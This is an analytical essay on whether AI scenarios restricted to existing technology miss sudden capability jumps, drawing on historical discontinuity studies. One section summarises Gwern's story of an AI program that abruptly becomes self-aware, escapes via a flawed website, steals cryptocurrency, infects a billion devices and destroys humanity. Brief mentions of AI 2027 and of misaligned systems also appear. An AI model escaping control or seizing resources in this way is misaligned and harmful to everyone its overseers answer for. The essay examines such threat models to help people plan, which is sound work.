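# Do AI scenarios built only on existing technology miss sudden jumps in capability?

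## The rule that a scenario may use only existing technology

An AI scenario is a detailed story of one possible future of artificial intelligence, covering which systems companies build and when, what people do with them, and what goes wrong. Governments, think tanks and independent writers publish scenarios to help others prepare, and a good one can be useful even if the future it describes is not the most likely. Some writers use only techniques that already exist or that someone has demonstrated. A handy label for this rule is "no vaporware", after the software industry's word for a product that a company announces but never ships. The rule keeps scenarios sober, but if the next large advance comes from a technique that nobody has demonstrated, a writer who follows the rule cannot describe it. Readers who planned around the scenario will then be unprepared for a sudden jump in capability.

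Scenario planning is older than AI. *Polyscene* (2026), a paper on generating scenarios by computer, describes it as preparing for the future without trying to forecast it. Analysts write a few credible stories of how the future might develop from present conditions, and the organisation works out a response to each. Planners at the oil company Shell, who made the method famous, wrote scenarios ranging from one in which producer states restricted supply to one with no crisis.

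A forecast attaches a probability or a date to an event, so it can later be proved wrong. Scenario writers usually don't do this. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five futures from the British government's science office, says its scenarios "are not predictions" and leaves their likelihood out of scope. Brookings' *The rise of the futurists* criticises policymakers who nonetheless draw predictions about AI from fictional scenarios. Shahar Avin (2024), reviewing ways to study the future of AI, finds that experts' predictions tend to fare poorly and puts more hope in workshops, scenarios and role-plays, provided they are "realistic, integrative, and data-driven". Allowing only existing technology is one way to make a scenario realistic.

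### What an invented device costs a story

A scenario comes true only if every step in it does, so its probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each assuming the earlier ones have happened. Twenty steps at 90% each give a probability of about 12%. Adding one device with a 5% chance of arriving on time lowers that to 0.6%, about the same reduction as adding 28 more steps at 90%. Yet detail makes a scenario seem more likely to readers. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people read a description of a woman named Linda and judged it more likely that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller, even though the first cannot be more likely than the second.

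In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made two objections to AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. He supposed that the plot needed eight independent conditions, each with a 5% chance, and calculated odds of about 4 in 100 billion. He also ridiculed one device, a channel through which a model thinks in dense internal signals instead of written words, as "science fiction mumbo jumbo". Invented technology is a practical risk for a writer who wants to persuade, because a reader who finds one device unbelievable can use it as a reason not to answer the rest. A story in which machines win with drones and malware gives that reader less to object to.

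Marcus's multiplication proves less than it seems to. His conditions are not independent, because each AI system in the scenario helps build the next, so success at one step raises the odds of success at the following one. More importantly, he calculated the chance of one exact story. If any one of the same eight 5% chances were enough to cause trouble, the chance that at least one happens would be about 34%. Planners care about this probability at least as much as the one Marcus calculated, because the harm may be similar whichever route leads to it.

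The rule also lets readers check a scenario's numbers, a benefit that does not depend on probabilities. An existing method has measurements of its cost, speed and failures, whereas a writer who invents a method can choose whatever numbers suit the plot.

### Three strengths of the rule

"Only existing technology" can mean different things. In its strict form, the rule permits only today's systems, so the story is about how people deploy them. Such a story can still be interesting. One of the main lessons of *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), is that wider use of current AI could by itself change the nature of work.

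The scaling form permits known methods at larger scale, with bigger models, more data and more chips, but leaves the result of scaling open. In "Plateau", one of CFG's scenarios, a training run in 2027 uses five times the computing power of any public model and a hybrid of two familiar training methods. In one ending, the run brings modest gains and investors pull out. In the other, the resulting system works reliably over much longer tasks, and rivals match it within months. Both endings start from the same methods and computing power, so a writer who keeps to the scaling form can include an abrupt improvement but has no reason to prefer one ending to the other.

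The feedback form of the rule also allows loops that already operate, above all the use of AI to speed up AI research. This makes the rule hard to enforce. Automated researchers are valuable because they discover things, so a scenario that runs the loop for a few years will depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet. The writer can say who makes them and how fast, but not what they are. Marcus objected to this in AI 2027, where a late system makes "substantial algorithmic strides" that are never described. A defender can reply that the loop itself exists, and that describing its future discoveries would mean inventing technology. Both are right, because the feedback form lets a plot depend on an undemonstrated technique but forbids the writer to name it.

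The word "demonstrated" can also be interpreted loosely. Researchers may have shown an effect in a tiny laboratory model without anyone knowing whether it occurs in a large one. A writer who assumes that it does is technically following the rule, but takes on much of the risk of assuming a technology that hasn't been invented.

A speculative scenario, by contrast, relies on a technique nobody has demonstrated, but it can still be rigorous. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) recommends "exploratory engineering", in which an author specifies a future technology, works through the physics and estimates what it would take to build. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communication satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI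 admits that it chose these successes to make its point and that the method might look worse if failures were included. The method also aims to show only that something can be built with enough resources, not when anyone will build it.

### Trend lines, jumps and slopes

All forms of the rule differ from trend extrapolation, which is forecasting by extending a measured line of past progress. Someone who extends a line relies on future inventions without naming them. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with a chart of British economic output, which follows a smooth exponential curve through the period of steam power. Someone who extended the early part of that curve would have been relying on railways without having heard of them.

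The strict and scaling forms of the rule can fall behind ordinary progress, even without a sudden jump. Suppose that every year the computing power behind the largest AI models triples and better methods double what each unit of it achieves, for a sixfold annual gain. A scenario that counts only the growth in computing power will project a threefold annual gain, and after five years it will be too low by a factor of 32. Someone comparing it with events might mistake the accumulated gap for a sudden breakthrough. Trend extrapolation avoids this error, but it misses a true jump because it assumes that the old rate continues.

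The word "sudden" needs some care. For example, a score might stand at 100 after rising by 10 points a year for a long time.

- In a jump in level, the next system scores 170 where the trend gave 110, and the old pace then resumes. The surplus of 60 points equals six years of earlier progress. The research group AI Impacts measures discontinuities in this way, in years of progress at the previous rate.
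- In a change of slope, the score starts to rise by 20 points a year. After one year it is only 10 points above the old line, and nobody can be sure that anything has happened. After six years the gap is again 60 points, but people have had six years to see it open.
- Fast but continuous progress is a line that was always steep. In 2025 CFG cited a finding that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete had doubled every seven months for six years. That pace multiplies the length more than a thousandfold over the period without a break anywhere.

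Of the three, only the jump in level is a discontinuity, and only it comes without warning in the trend line. All three may still feel like a shock to someone who checks only every few years. Many arguments about whether AI progress will be "sudden" are about how long it will take, which is a separate matter because a continuous process can be over in months.

### A jump written under the rule

A scenario can follow this rule and still depict a sudden jump in capability. In the 2022 short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, Gwern sets out to imagine a "hard takeoff", a leap from ordinary AI to overwhelming power, with "solely known sorts of NN & scaling effects". NNs, or neural networks, are the programs behind modern AI, and they learn by adjusting large sets of numbers. Scaling effects are changes in performance that come from making the networks bigger or training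 them longer.

In Gwern's story, a researcher at an invented company starts a routine overnight experiment with HQU, a program that evolves learning algorithms by trial and error. The run is too small to trigger a legal reporting requirement. During the night HQU "suddenly groks a set of tasks". Grokking is a real phenomenon in which a network that fitted its training examples long ago abruptly begins to solve the general problem behind them. HQU now has a concept of itself as an agent in a world. Nobody was watching the researcher's charts, where the event would have looked like a small bump. Experts in the story had wrongly concluded from scaling trends that this ability would require models at least a hundred times larger.

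Gwern suggests several possible causes. The program may have stumbled on a single useful constant, fixed a hidden fault in how it stores memories, revived a design abandoned thirty years earlier, or been lucky. Listing alternatives is clever because, by the arithmetic described above, no single cause has to be probable. But like trend extrapolation, the story depends on an improvement that Gwern does not specify.

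From there the program breaks out through a badly written website, steals cryptocurrency, rents computing power and infects a billion devices, and within weeks humanity is finished. Much of the equipment in the scenario did not exist in 2022.

| Element of the story | Its standing in 2022 | Mildest form of the rule that admits it |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt learning late in training | Researchers had shown it in small networks | Scaling |
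| "TPUv10" chips | Google's AI chips were several generations short of this | Scaling |
| Large networks that keep learning without forgetting | Unsolved | None |
| A far better training method, which the program discovers itself | Unknown, and the story gives no design | Feedback |
| Self-replicating nanomachines that attack people | Nobody had demonstrated them | None |

The second exception, the nanomachines, comes late, and the plot could work without them. The first, continual learning, is harder to remove because it lets HQU carry its new self-image from one task to the next. Continual learning has remained difficult. In the slower scenarios that GO-Science published in 2026, AI systems in 2030 still struggle to retain skills they learn after release. Gwern's jump does come from a known effect, but the route from the jump to the catastrophe needs more than the technology he said the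 story would use.

*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* links to many research papers, and readers on the forum LessWrong argued over what the links achieve. One reader, who knew most of the cited work, could not form a consistent picture of how HQU was built. Another, LGS, complained that many links do not support the claims they are attached to, and gave the example of MuZero, a game-playing program. Gwern cites it as an example of networks that learn to search through possible moves internally, but MuZero's designers built the search in by hand. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, answered that MuZero trains its network to imitate the results of that search, so the network may learn to do some searching itself. LGS replied that the paper contains no evidence that it does.

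A harsher reader called the scenario's citations a "Gish Gallop", a debater's trick of piling up more arguments than an opponent can answer. Others defended them as support for each step of a single argument. The scenario does have that form, but its plot also depends on the links between steps, which the citations don't support. A paper on grokking, for example, supports the claim that networks can learn abruptly, but not the claim that a network that does so will come to see itself as an agent and act on it. One reader thought the widest gap was in the physical world, and asked how a program that controls the internet would build anything without factories. Gwern replied by pointing to the tens of thousands of gene-synthesis firms "which will exist in the future", which again went beyond what exists now.

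### A jump left out of the grid

Institutions that write scenarios usually start from a list of uncertainties rather than a plot, and a sudden jump in capability can drop out at that stage without anyone deciding to exclude it. CFG has described its process in unusual detail. Between August 2024 and April 2025, its team listed 25 parameters that could alter important decisions about AI, then cut them to nine core ones. A core parameter could be neither too far "upstream" in the chain of causes nor merely a consequence of something else. The team treated each core parameter as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations. It then discarded those that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten storylines.

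"Discontinuous take-off", which CFG defined as a leading developer going from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in under a month, was one of the 25 parameters. CFG left it off the core list of nine, saying that such a leap is upstream and "mostly leads to a higher chance of misalignment", meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. The core list already had a parameter for whether developers can align advanced systems. CFG also left out "Data wall breached", a parameter for a technical solution to the shortage of training text.

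CFG kept automated AI research in its scenarios, defining it as at least a threefold speed-up of the whole research process. The scenarios therefore include the feedback loop but not a sudden leap in capability. The fastest storyline does end in superintelligence, so the team did not assume slow progress. But the figures behind the storylines differ mainly in their growth rates. The largest training run initially grows 3.5-fold a year in "Take-off" and 2.5-fold in "Plateau", and both rates decline afterwards.

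The reasoning is sound as a way to avoid counting the same thing twice, but it leaves out how fast things happen, which matters to people who work on AI safety. CFG's question about alignment has the same answer whether alignment fails over three years or within a month, though the slower failure leaves time to notice and respond. Other official sets also vary the speed of progress. The four futures in OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* range from stalled to accelerated. GO-Science mentions "sudden breakthroughs" from new kinds of model in its slowest scenario, but places them in a short outlook to 2040, after the story has ended.

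### Misses and false alarms

Testing whether the rule makes scenarios miss sudden jumps in capability means counting two kinds of error. A miss is a jump that happened but was not in the scenario, and a false alarm is a jump in the scenario that did not happen. Counting only misses would favour writers who predict the most breakthroughs, since someone who predicts one every year will never miss one.

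Scenarios are hard to score because their authors do not offer them as predictions, and a set of five may include a jump in only one of its stories. The fair way to score a set is to ask what a reader who took it seriously would have prepared for, and to count a false alarm if that preparation proved unnecessary. Vague dates make scoring harder still. Gwern's story is set in "20XX", so its timing cannot be proved wrong in any particular year, and for the same reason it deserves little credit for foresight.

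Showing that anchored scenarios, those written under the rule, systematically miss jumps requires more than a few examples of missed jumps. It requires a fair number of cases, chosen without regard to how they turned out, including the many technologies that never jumped. It also requires a comparison with speculative scenarios and trend extrapolations from the same period, because a jump that everybody missed is little evidence about the effect of the rule. Finally, the rule must have caused the misses. If a jump came from a method that already existed and the writer was too cautious to include it, a looser rule would not have helped.

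Even a clear pattern of misses would not settle which kind of scenario to use, because the choice also depends on false alarms. In an invented example, ten of a hundred episodes contain a jump. Anchored scenarios predict two of the ten and produce three false alarms, while speculative ones predict six and produce 45. The speculative scenarios cut the misses from eight to four but add 42 false alarms, so they are the better choice only if a miss does more than about ten times as much harm as a false alarm.

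For some dangers, scenarios built only on existing technology plausibly do miss sudden jumps in capability. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare advanced AI with a conflict over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for even if they think it unlikely. They also call for monitoring that can "detect discontinuities rather than just extrapolate trends". With such monitoring, a government could recognise a jump within days, and failing to foresee it would do less harm.

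## How jumps are measured and how common they are

AI has a short history, so researchers who want to know how often progress jumps have to look at other technologies. For AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), Katja Grace and three colleagues gathered historical data on subjects from bridges to syphilis and looked for moments when a technology suddenly got far ahead of its past trend.

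### Converting a jump into years

Counting jumps in years of earlier progress makes a taller tower comparable with a faster telegram. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a metric, such as the pounds of cotton one worker can clean in a day, and collect its record values over time.
2. Work out the past rate of progress from the records before the new one.
3. Divide the improvement since the last record by that rate. The result is how many years the improvement would normally have taken.
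4. Subtract the years that actually passed.

As a formula:

discontinuity in years = (new value − last value) ÷ past rate − years elapsed

In the group's example, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention has now raised it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate but took only five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For exponential trends, the calculation uses ratios instead of differences. If a metric that normally doubles every ten years grows eightfold in five years, it has made 30 years of progress, a discontinuity of 25 years.

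Because of the subtraction in the last step, a technology that stands still for a century and then makes up all the lost progress at once has a discontinuity of zero, however dramatic the jump seemed at the time.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years "moderate" and a bigger one "large". It also calls a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judges by eye that the new point clearly departs from an established trend. Many points land far from the best-fitting line only because the earlier data are so sparse that almost any line would fit them.

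The past rate also depends on judgement. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* assumes that progress is linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else. It keeps the old rate as the baseline after one surprising record and switches to a faster one only after two in a row. A change in growth rate can therefore count as one or two discontinuities before the baseline is updated. The Egyptian pyramids are an example. The tallest known structures took seven thousand years to grow from 5 to 13 metres, and then five successive pyramids raised the record to 146.5 metres in about a century. The first of the five, the Pyramid of Djoser, counts as a large robust discontinuity, but Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, considers the change in growth rate the more basic event.

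### Ten events in 38 trends

The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty of the trends contained at least one discontinuity of more than ten years, and 15 contained one of more than a hundred. In total they counted 88 discontinuities, which came from 63 events because a single event can break several trends. Only 20 of the 88 were robust, and only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14:

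| Event | Year | What jumped | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
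| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of a bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic | 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Grace found no clear jump from several famous inventions. Penicillin didn't cause a jump of even ten years in the trend of American deaths from syphilis. The performance of particle accelerators and of telecommunications rose smoothly. The printing press sped up the growth of book production, cutting its doubling time from 104 years to 43, but Grace didn't find a clear break from the earlier, noisy trend.

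On average, a trend had one large robust discontinuity per thousand years. A forecaster who ignores these jumps, which made up 1.4% of new data points, leaves out 14% of all progress in these trends.

The annual figure depends heavily on how the trends are combined. AI Impacts calculated a rate for each trend and then averaged the rates, which gives a century of good modern data the same weight as several millennia of archaeological data. Pooling all the years of all the trends gives a discontinuity rate of only about 0.02% a year, mostly because of thousands of early years with poor data.

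AI Impacts describes its results as a loose upper bound on how common discontinuities are in similar trends. The researchers looked specifically for jumps, collecting about ninety suggestions through Facebook, Quora, a cash bounty and image searches for graphs showing abrupt changes, then kept the ones for which they could find data. This method favors trends that jumped, so it probably overstates how common jumps are. The bound is loose partly because the researchers studied some trends only over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them, which would have the opposite effect.

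Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress at some point, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. After the 1987 superconductor, for instance, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. The method also partly produces it, since a trend that suddenly steepens will often produce a point far above the old line. If the pattern holds, progress in a scenario with a jump should usually stay faster afterwards instead of returning to its old rate.

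### The Great Eastern and the choice of curve

The size of a discontinuity depends heavily on which curve researchers fit to past data. The Great Eastern, a Victorian steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. The researchers had no long record of the world's largest ships, so they used the Royal Navy's biggest warships as a stand-in. Three years before the Great Eastern, the world's largest ship was only about 4% bigger than the largest of those warships, so the trend for all ships cannot have been much steeper than the trend for warships.

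The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if warship size is assumed to have grown exponentially. That trend is so slow, at 0.4% a year or a fivefold increase in 400 years, that any big ship looks centuries early. But the warships' growth was speeding up. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) reports that a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever faster and reaches infinity at a definite date, fits the data without any discontinuity of more than ten years. Linear or exponential curves leave eleven such discontinuities in tonnage and six in displacement. The Great Eastern was 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbola, and it could hardly have been further ahead, because the curve reaches infinite size by the late 1860s.

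The hyperbola soon failed. By many measures, it took about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the Great Eastern. But someone fitting curves in 1858 couldn't have known that, and might reasonably have preferred the hyperbola because it fitted best. An analyst who can choose any curve after the event can make nearly every jump disappear. The group's preference for straight lines and exponentials guards against this, but it also makes steady acceleration look like a series of jumps. If AI progress were speeding up smoothly, an exponential baseline would likewise produce one apparent break after another.

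Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who has done two studies of discontinuities, measured the Great Eastern differently in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*. He counted how long it took for a longer ship to appear, which was 41 years, until 1899. This measure needs no fitted curve, but nobody can calculate it until the record is broken.

The measured size of a jump depends on the scale used for progress as well as the curve fitted to it. Sempere also studied the fastest journeys around the world. The first plane to set the record, in 1931, was 11 years ahead of the trend if progress is measured in days saved, and 40.5 years ahead if it is measured in halvings of the journey time. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was 1 year ahead on the first scale and 27.5 years ahead on the second. Halvings are the more sensible scale here, because a straight-line trend in days saved eventually leads to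 negative journey times.

### Features, performance and value

The choice of metric can matter even more. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built. That trend had barely moved since the pyramids, and when a trend is nearly flat, even a small improvement equals many years of progress. The tower was only 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest freestanding structure then in existence, because some earlier record holders had fallen down or lost height and their successors had made that trend steeper. Three cathedrals that never held the all-time record also count as jumps of more than a century in the second trend.

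The first transatlantic telegraph cable shows that a jump can be limited to a narrow use. The cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, while the fastest ships took about nine days to carry a letter. For a message of 140 characters, the cable was two thousand years ahead of the trend, but a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

AI Impacts sorted its metrics by how close each comes to what people ultimately want. A feature is a desirable characteristic that isn't the main point, such as the size of a ship. A performance proxy roughly measures the purpose of the activity, and a value proxy measures what people gain after costs. It also separated products, which people use, from technical quantities such as the energy of a particle.

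| Kind of metric | Trends | Share with a discontinuity over 10 years | Share with one over 100 years | Discontinuities per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature (ship size) | 16 | 81% | 69% | 4.6 |
| Technical feature (light intensity) | 8 | 50% | 38% | 1.0 |
| Product performance proxy (cotton cleaned per worker) | 6 | 33% | 0% | 0.3 |
| All other kinds | 8 | 13% | 13% | 0.6 |

Product features appear to be much more prone to jumps than performance proxies, with jumps in 13 of 16 trends (81%) compared with two of six (33%), but these samples are small. If both were equally prone to jumps, a gap at least this wide in favour of features would still occur about 5% of the time. Even that figure assumes that the trends are independent, and several are different measurements of the same ships or buildings. People may also be better at noticing jumps in features, because features are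 easier to measure.

The pattern nevertheless has a plausible explanation. A builder who wants the world's biggest ship can sacrifice everything else to get it. The Great Eastern ran at a loss for years, and its owners never filled its holds. Value depends on many things at once, including cost, reliability and demand, and a leap in one doesn't improve the others. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the earlier trend in explosive power per unit of weight, but the researchers found no clear progress in the cost of a given explosion.

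Most AI benchmarks resemble features or performance proxies. A score on a set of coding problems measures something that programmers want, but it leaves out the price of running the model and the time people spend checking its work. A measure of economic value would be a value proxy. If AI follows the historical pattern, jumps in benchmark scores should be more common than jumps in economic value, so a scenario writer should hesitate before inferring a sudden change in the economy from a sudden rise in a score. The evidence on value is very thin, though. Grace notes that the investigation included only three value proxies. None had a discontinuity, but they were hard to measure, so jumps would have been easy to miss.

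Real-world effects can also change suddenly while benchmark scores rise smoothly. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* points out that a steady trend may allow a good guess at next year's score without showing which score matters in the real world. If a job has twenty steps and a single failure ruins it, the chances of success at each step multiply, as they do in a twenty-step scenario. A system that succeeds at each step 90% of the time finishes the job only 12% of the time, which makes it nearly useless. Raising the per-step rate by nine points, to 99%, makes it fairly dependable, because it then finishes 82% of the time.

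People who work on AI safety also have reason to care about some features for their own sake. A sudden gain in the ability to break into computers could be dangerous long before it showed up in economic statistics. Commenting on Sempere's second study, someone from AI Impacts similarly found a jump in the ability to diagnose cancer much less worrying than one in the ability to predict geopolitics.

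### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

That study, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, tries to avoid the bias towards jumps. Sempere took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's list of histories of technology, whose editors were presumably not thinking about discontinuities when they compiled it. He read mainly the Wikipedia article on each technology and judged whether progress had ever jumped. He decided that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He rated 12 of the discontinuities as big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies.

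The wider sample is less precise, because Sempere didn't require a metric or a fitted trend. In his spreadsheet, *Added techprior database* (2020), he assigns a big discontinuity to aluminium because new chemical processes made it cheap, and to the car because of the speed of Ford's production. He assigns one to aviation because the Wright brothers were "more analytical and capable than any before them", which explains their success but doesn't measure it. He thinks roller coasters and condoms probably had none. Sempere admits in the spreadsheet that he knew almost nothing about some of the fields, and in the study that his interest in discontinuities may have led him to see too many.

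To compare his results with those of AI Impacts, Sempere assumed that a third of his 12 big discontinuities would turn out to be large and robust under closer study. He based that fraction on AI Impacts' finding that 32% of its trends contained at least one such jump. That leaves four technologies out of 50, or 8%, which he rounded to 10%.

The commenter from AI Impacts thought the estimate reasonable but questioned how the two figures fit together. AI Impacts collects suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, removes the weak candidates after a quick look, and removes more after measuring them. The 32% applies to trends that have already passed the early screening, whereas Sempere's survey estimates how many technologies would pass it. Because the figures cover successive stages, multiplying them makes sense if the same kind of candidate passes through both.

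AI Impacts had investigated eight of Sempere's 50 technologies, which allows a small test of his estimate. He had listed seven of the eight as plausibly big discontinuities, and AI Impacts had found three discontinuities among the eight, all large and robust. Three out of seven is about 43%, and using that in place of Sempere's third raises the overall figure from 8% to 10%. Sempere replied that the difference means little with only eight cases. If the true rate were 32%, finding three discontinuities in eight cases would be almost as likely as finding two.

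The commenter also worried that a broad field such as robotics, which contains many separate technologies, has more chances to contain a jump than a narrow one such as condoms. Sempere checked this by dividing his list into 21 broad and 29 narrow fields. Both groups had big discontinuities in 24% of cases, though medium ones were more common in the broad group (29% against 10%). AI is a broad field, but this test gives little reason to think its breadth makes a big jump more likely.

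Another reader rejected the exercise, arguing that with enough archival work, almost any development can be made to look continuous on some graph, and that what matters is whether its effects seemed sudden to the people who had to respond. European ships may have grown steadily, for example, but this did not help the Aztecs. Sempere replied that he hadn't been explaining jumps away. He had counted radar as a discontinuity despite its many intermediate versions, because wartime development was so fast that it overwhelmed German submarines. The objection still matters for planners, who may not be watching the relevant graph, but it is as much about how well people monitor progress as about whether progress is continuous.

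### The chance of a jump within ten years

If a trend has a 0.1% chance of a large robust discontinuity each year, its chance over ten years is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. Other readings of the same two projects give different answers:

| Assumption | Chance of a large robust jump in one trend over ten years |
|---|---|
| AI Impacts' average of 0.001 a year | 1% |
| AI Impacts' average for trends that had at least one (0.002 a year) | 2% |
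| Sempere's general estimate: 10% of technologies, 1% a year for those | 1% |
| Sempere's guess for AI: 30%, then 2% a year | 5 to 6% |
| AI Impacts' 1.4% of new data points, with ten new records in the decade | 13% |

The agreement at 1% is weaker evidence than it seems, because both estimates depend on which trends and years are counted. AI Impacts chose trends that were likely to jump, so its figure should be higher than one from an unselected list. But some of its trends also include thousands of years of ancient history with few jumps, which lower the average. Of its 14 large robust discontinuities, 11 happened after 1800. That would be about 1.3% per trend per decade if all 38 trends covered 1800 to 2020, but many covered less, so the true modern rate in these trends was higher. Sempere counts from 1750 or the beginning of the technology, whichever came later, and leaves out printing.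 If he counts from the first mention of each technology, the average wait for a big discontinuity rises from 88 years to 1,055.

Counting by data points gives a much higher number because AI sets records often. With 40 new records in a decade, the same calculation would give 43%. That figure can't be right as it stands, because frequent records usually mean smaller steps, and publishing results more often doesn't make jumps more likely. A rate per year has the opposite problem because it treats a decade of intense AI research the same as a decade of medieval cathedral building.

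The chance of a jump somewhere in AI is higher than the 1% chance for one trend. If someone follows 20 independent metrics for ten years, and each has a 0.1% chance of jumping per year, the chance that at least one jumps is 18%. Real AI metrics rise together, so the true figure would be lower, but it would still exceed 1%. When Sempere's readers discussed whether GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, was a discontinuity, the answer depended on the metric. GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the largest language model of a few months earlier, but its ability to predict text seemed to follow the existing trend. One reader argued that a jump in any strategically important ability would count, whether or not the usual metric showed it.

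These rates are hard to apply to AI mainly because they measure jumps in years of progress, and a hundred years of progress, which is modest in a slow trend, is absurdly large in a fast one. If the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every seven months, a ten-year discontinuity would multiply that length by about 145,000, and a hundred-year discontinuity would turn a one-hour task into one far longer than the age of the universe. Readers of Sempere's study found the same effect in computing power. One of them calculated that a secret trillion-dollar project, spending ten thousand times as much as the largest known AI projects of the time, would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend, too little for AI Impacts to count it as even a moderate discontinuity.

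This also weakens the evidence from the two AI trends in the investigation, neither of which had a discontinuity of ten years. The best chess program of 2008 was four years ahead of an otherwise very smooth trend. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that helped start the current wave of AI, was a few years ahead of a trend based on only two years of competition results. Ten-year jumps are even harder to register on a test with a maximum score. If scores out of 100 have been rising by ten points a year, a leap from zero to a perfect score in one year is only nine years ahead of the trend.

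A base rate for AI should therefore include much smaller jumps. On the seven-month trend, a jump equal to two years of progress would lengthen the tasks an agent can complete about elevenfold, from an hour to more than a working day. Safety researchers' tests and safeguards might no longer suit the new systems. AI Impacts counted only jumps of at least ten years, so its counts can't be used to estimate how often jumps of this size occur.

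## What causes a sudden jump, and which causes the rule can represent

The history of other technologies gives little guidance on AI jumps worth only a year or two of progress. The possible causes of such jumps are more informative, because a scenario built only on existing technology can still include a jump whose cause already exists. The six main possible causes can combine.

| Cause | What usually appears in the trend | Mildest form of the rule that admits it |
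|---|---|---|
| A pass-or-fail measure on steady progress | A steep rise in one score above a smooth line | Scaling |
| Sudden generalisation during training | A jump in one skill | Scaling |
| An overhang | Many more AI systems at work, or a return to the old trend | Strict for copies of today's systems, scaling for bigger training runs |
| Concentrated spending | A jump of a year or two | Scaling |
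| AI that speeds up AI research | A change of slope | Feedback |
| A new principle | Anything from no visible change to a very large jump | None, if the writer has to name it |

### A pass mark on top of steady progress

If one mistake ruins a 50-step task, an AI system that gets each step right with probability p finishes it with probability p⁵⁰. That is 0.5% at 90% reliability per step and 60% at 99%, and nothing sudden has to happen in between. If developers halve the error rate every year, the system goes from almost useless to more often right than wrong in three years:

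| Year | Errors per step | Success on the 50-step task | Length of task it finishes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 1 | 5% | 8% | 14 steps |
| 2 | 2.5% | 28% | 27 steps |
| 3 | 1.25% | 53% | 55 steps |
| 4 | 0.6% | 73% | 111 steps |

The last column uses a formula from Sinha, Arun and colleagues' *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). If a system gets each step right with probability p, it can complete tasks of about ln(s) ÷ ln(p) steps with success rate s. All three columns describe the same progress, but the error rate seems to level off, the success rate rises sharply, and the task length doubles steadily.

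The formula assumes that every step carries the same risk. To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words with a number attached to each and asked for a running total, one word per turn. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. Models made more mistakes when the conversation contained their earlier ones, but models trained to reason before answering didn't have this weakness. DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning couldn't complete four steps in a single turn, while R1, its reasoning version, completed over 100. This improvement was also abrupt, but it came from a change in method.

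Tasks also differ in difficulty, which makes the jump more gradual. Suppose a system is 99% reliable per step on half of its 50-step tasks and 81% reliable per step on the other half. Its average reliability per step is 90%, but it finishes about 30% of the tasks. It would finish only about 0.5% if it were 90% reliable per step on every task.

Real agents are hard to fit into either picture. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent's risk of failure is constant for each minute a human would need. Every agent would then have a half-life, the length of task it completes half the time, and the tasks it completes 80% of the time would be about a third as long. METR, a research group that tests AI agents, reports in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that they are between a sixth and a quarter as long. Ord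 has since concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. But in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ruiqi Zhao proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same success rates as a falling risk. In four experiments, Zhao also found that two open models did worse on the same opening steps when the whole task had twice as many steps. A writer who raises an agent's reliability on short tasks to the 50th power, to estimate its reliability on tasks 50 times as long, could therefore get a figure that is too high or too low.

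An anchored scenario can still include this kind of jump. The writer projects the error rate under the scaling form of the rule and works out when each task becomes feasible. In the strict form, the error rate stays at today's level.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

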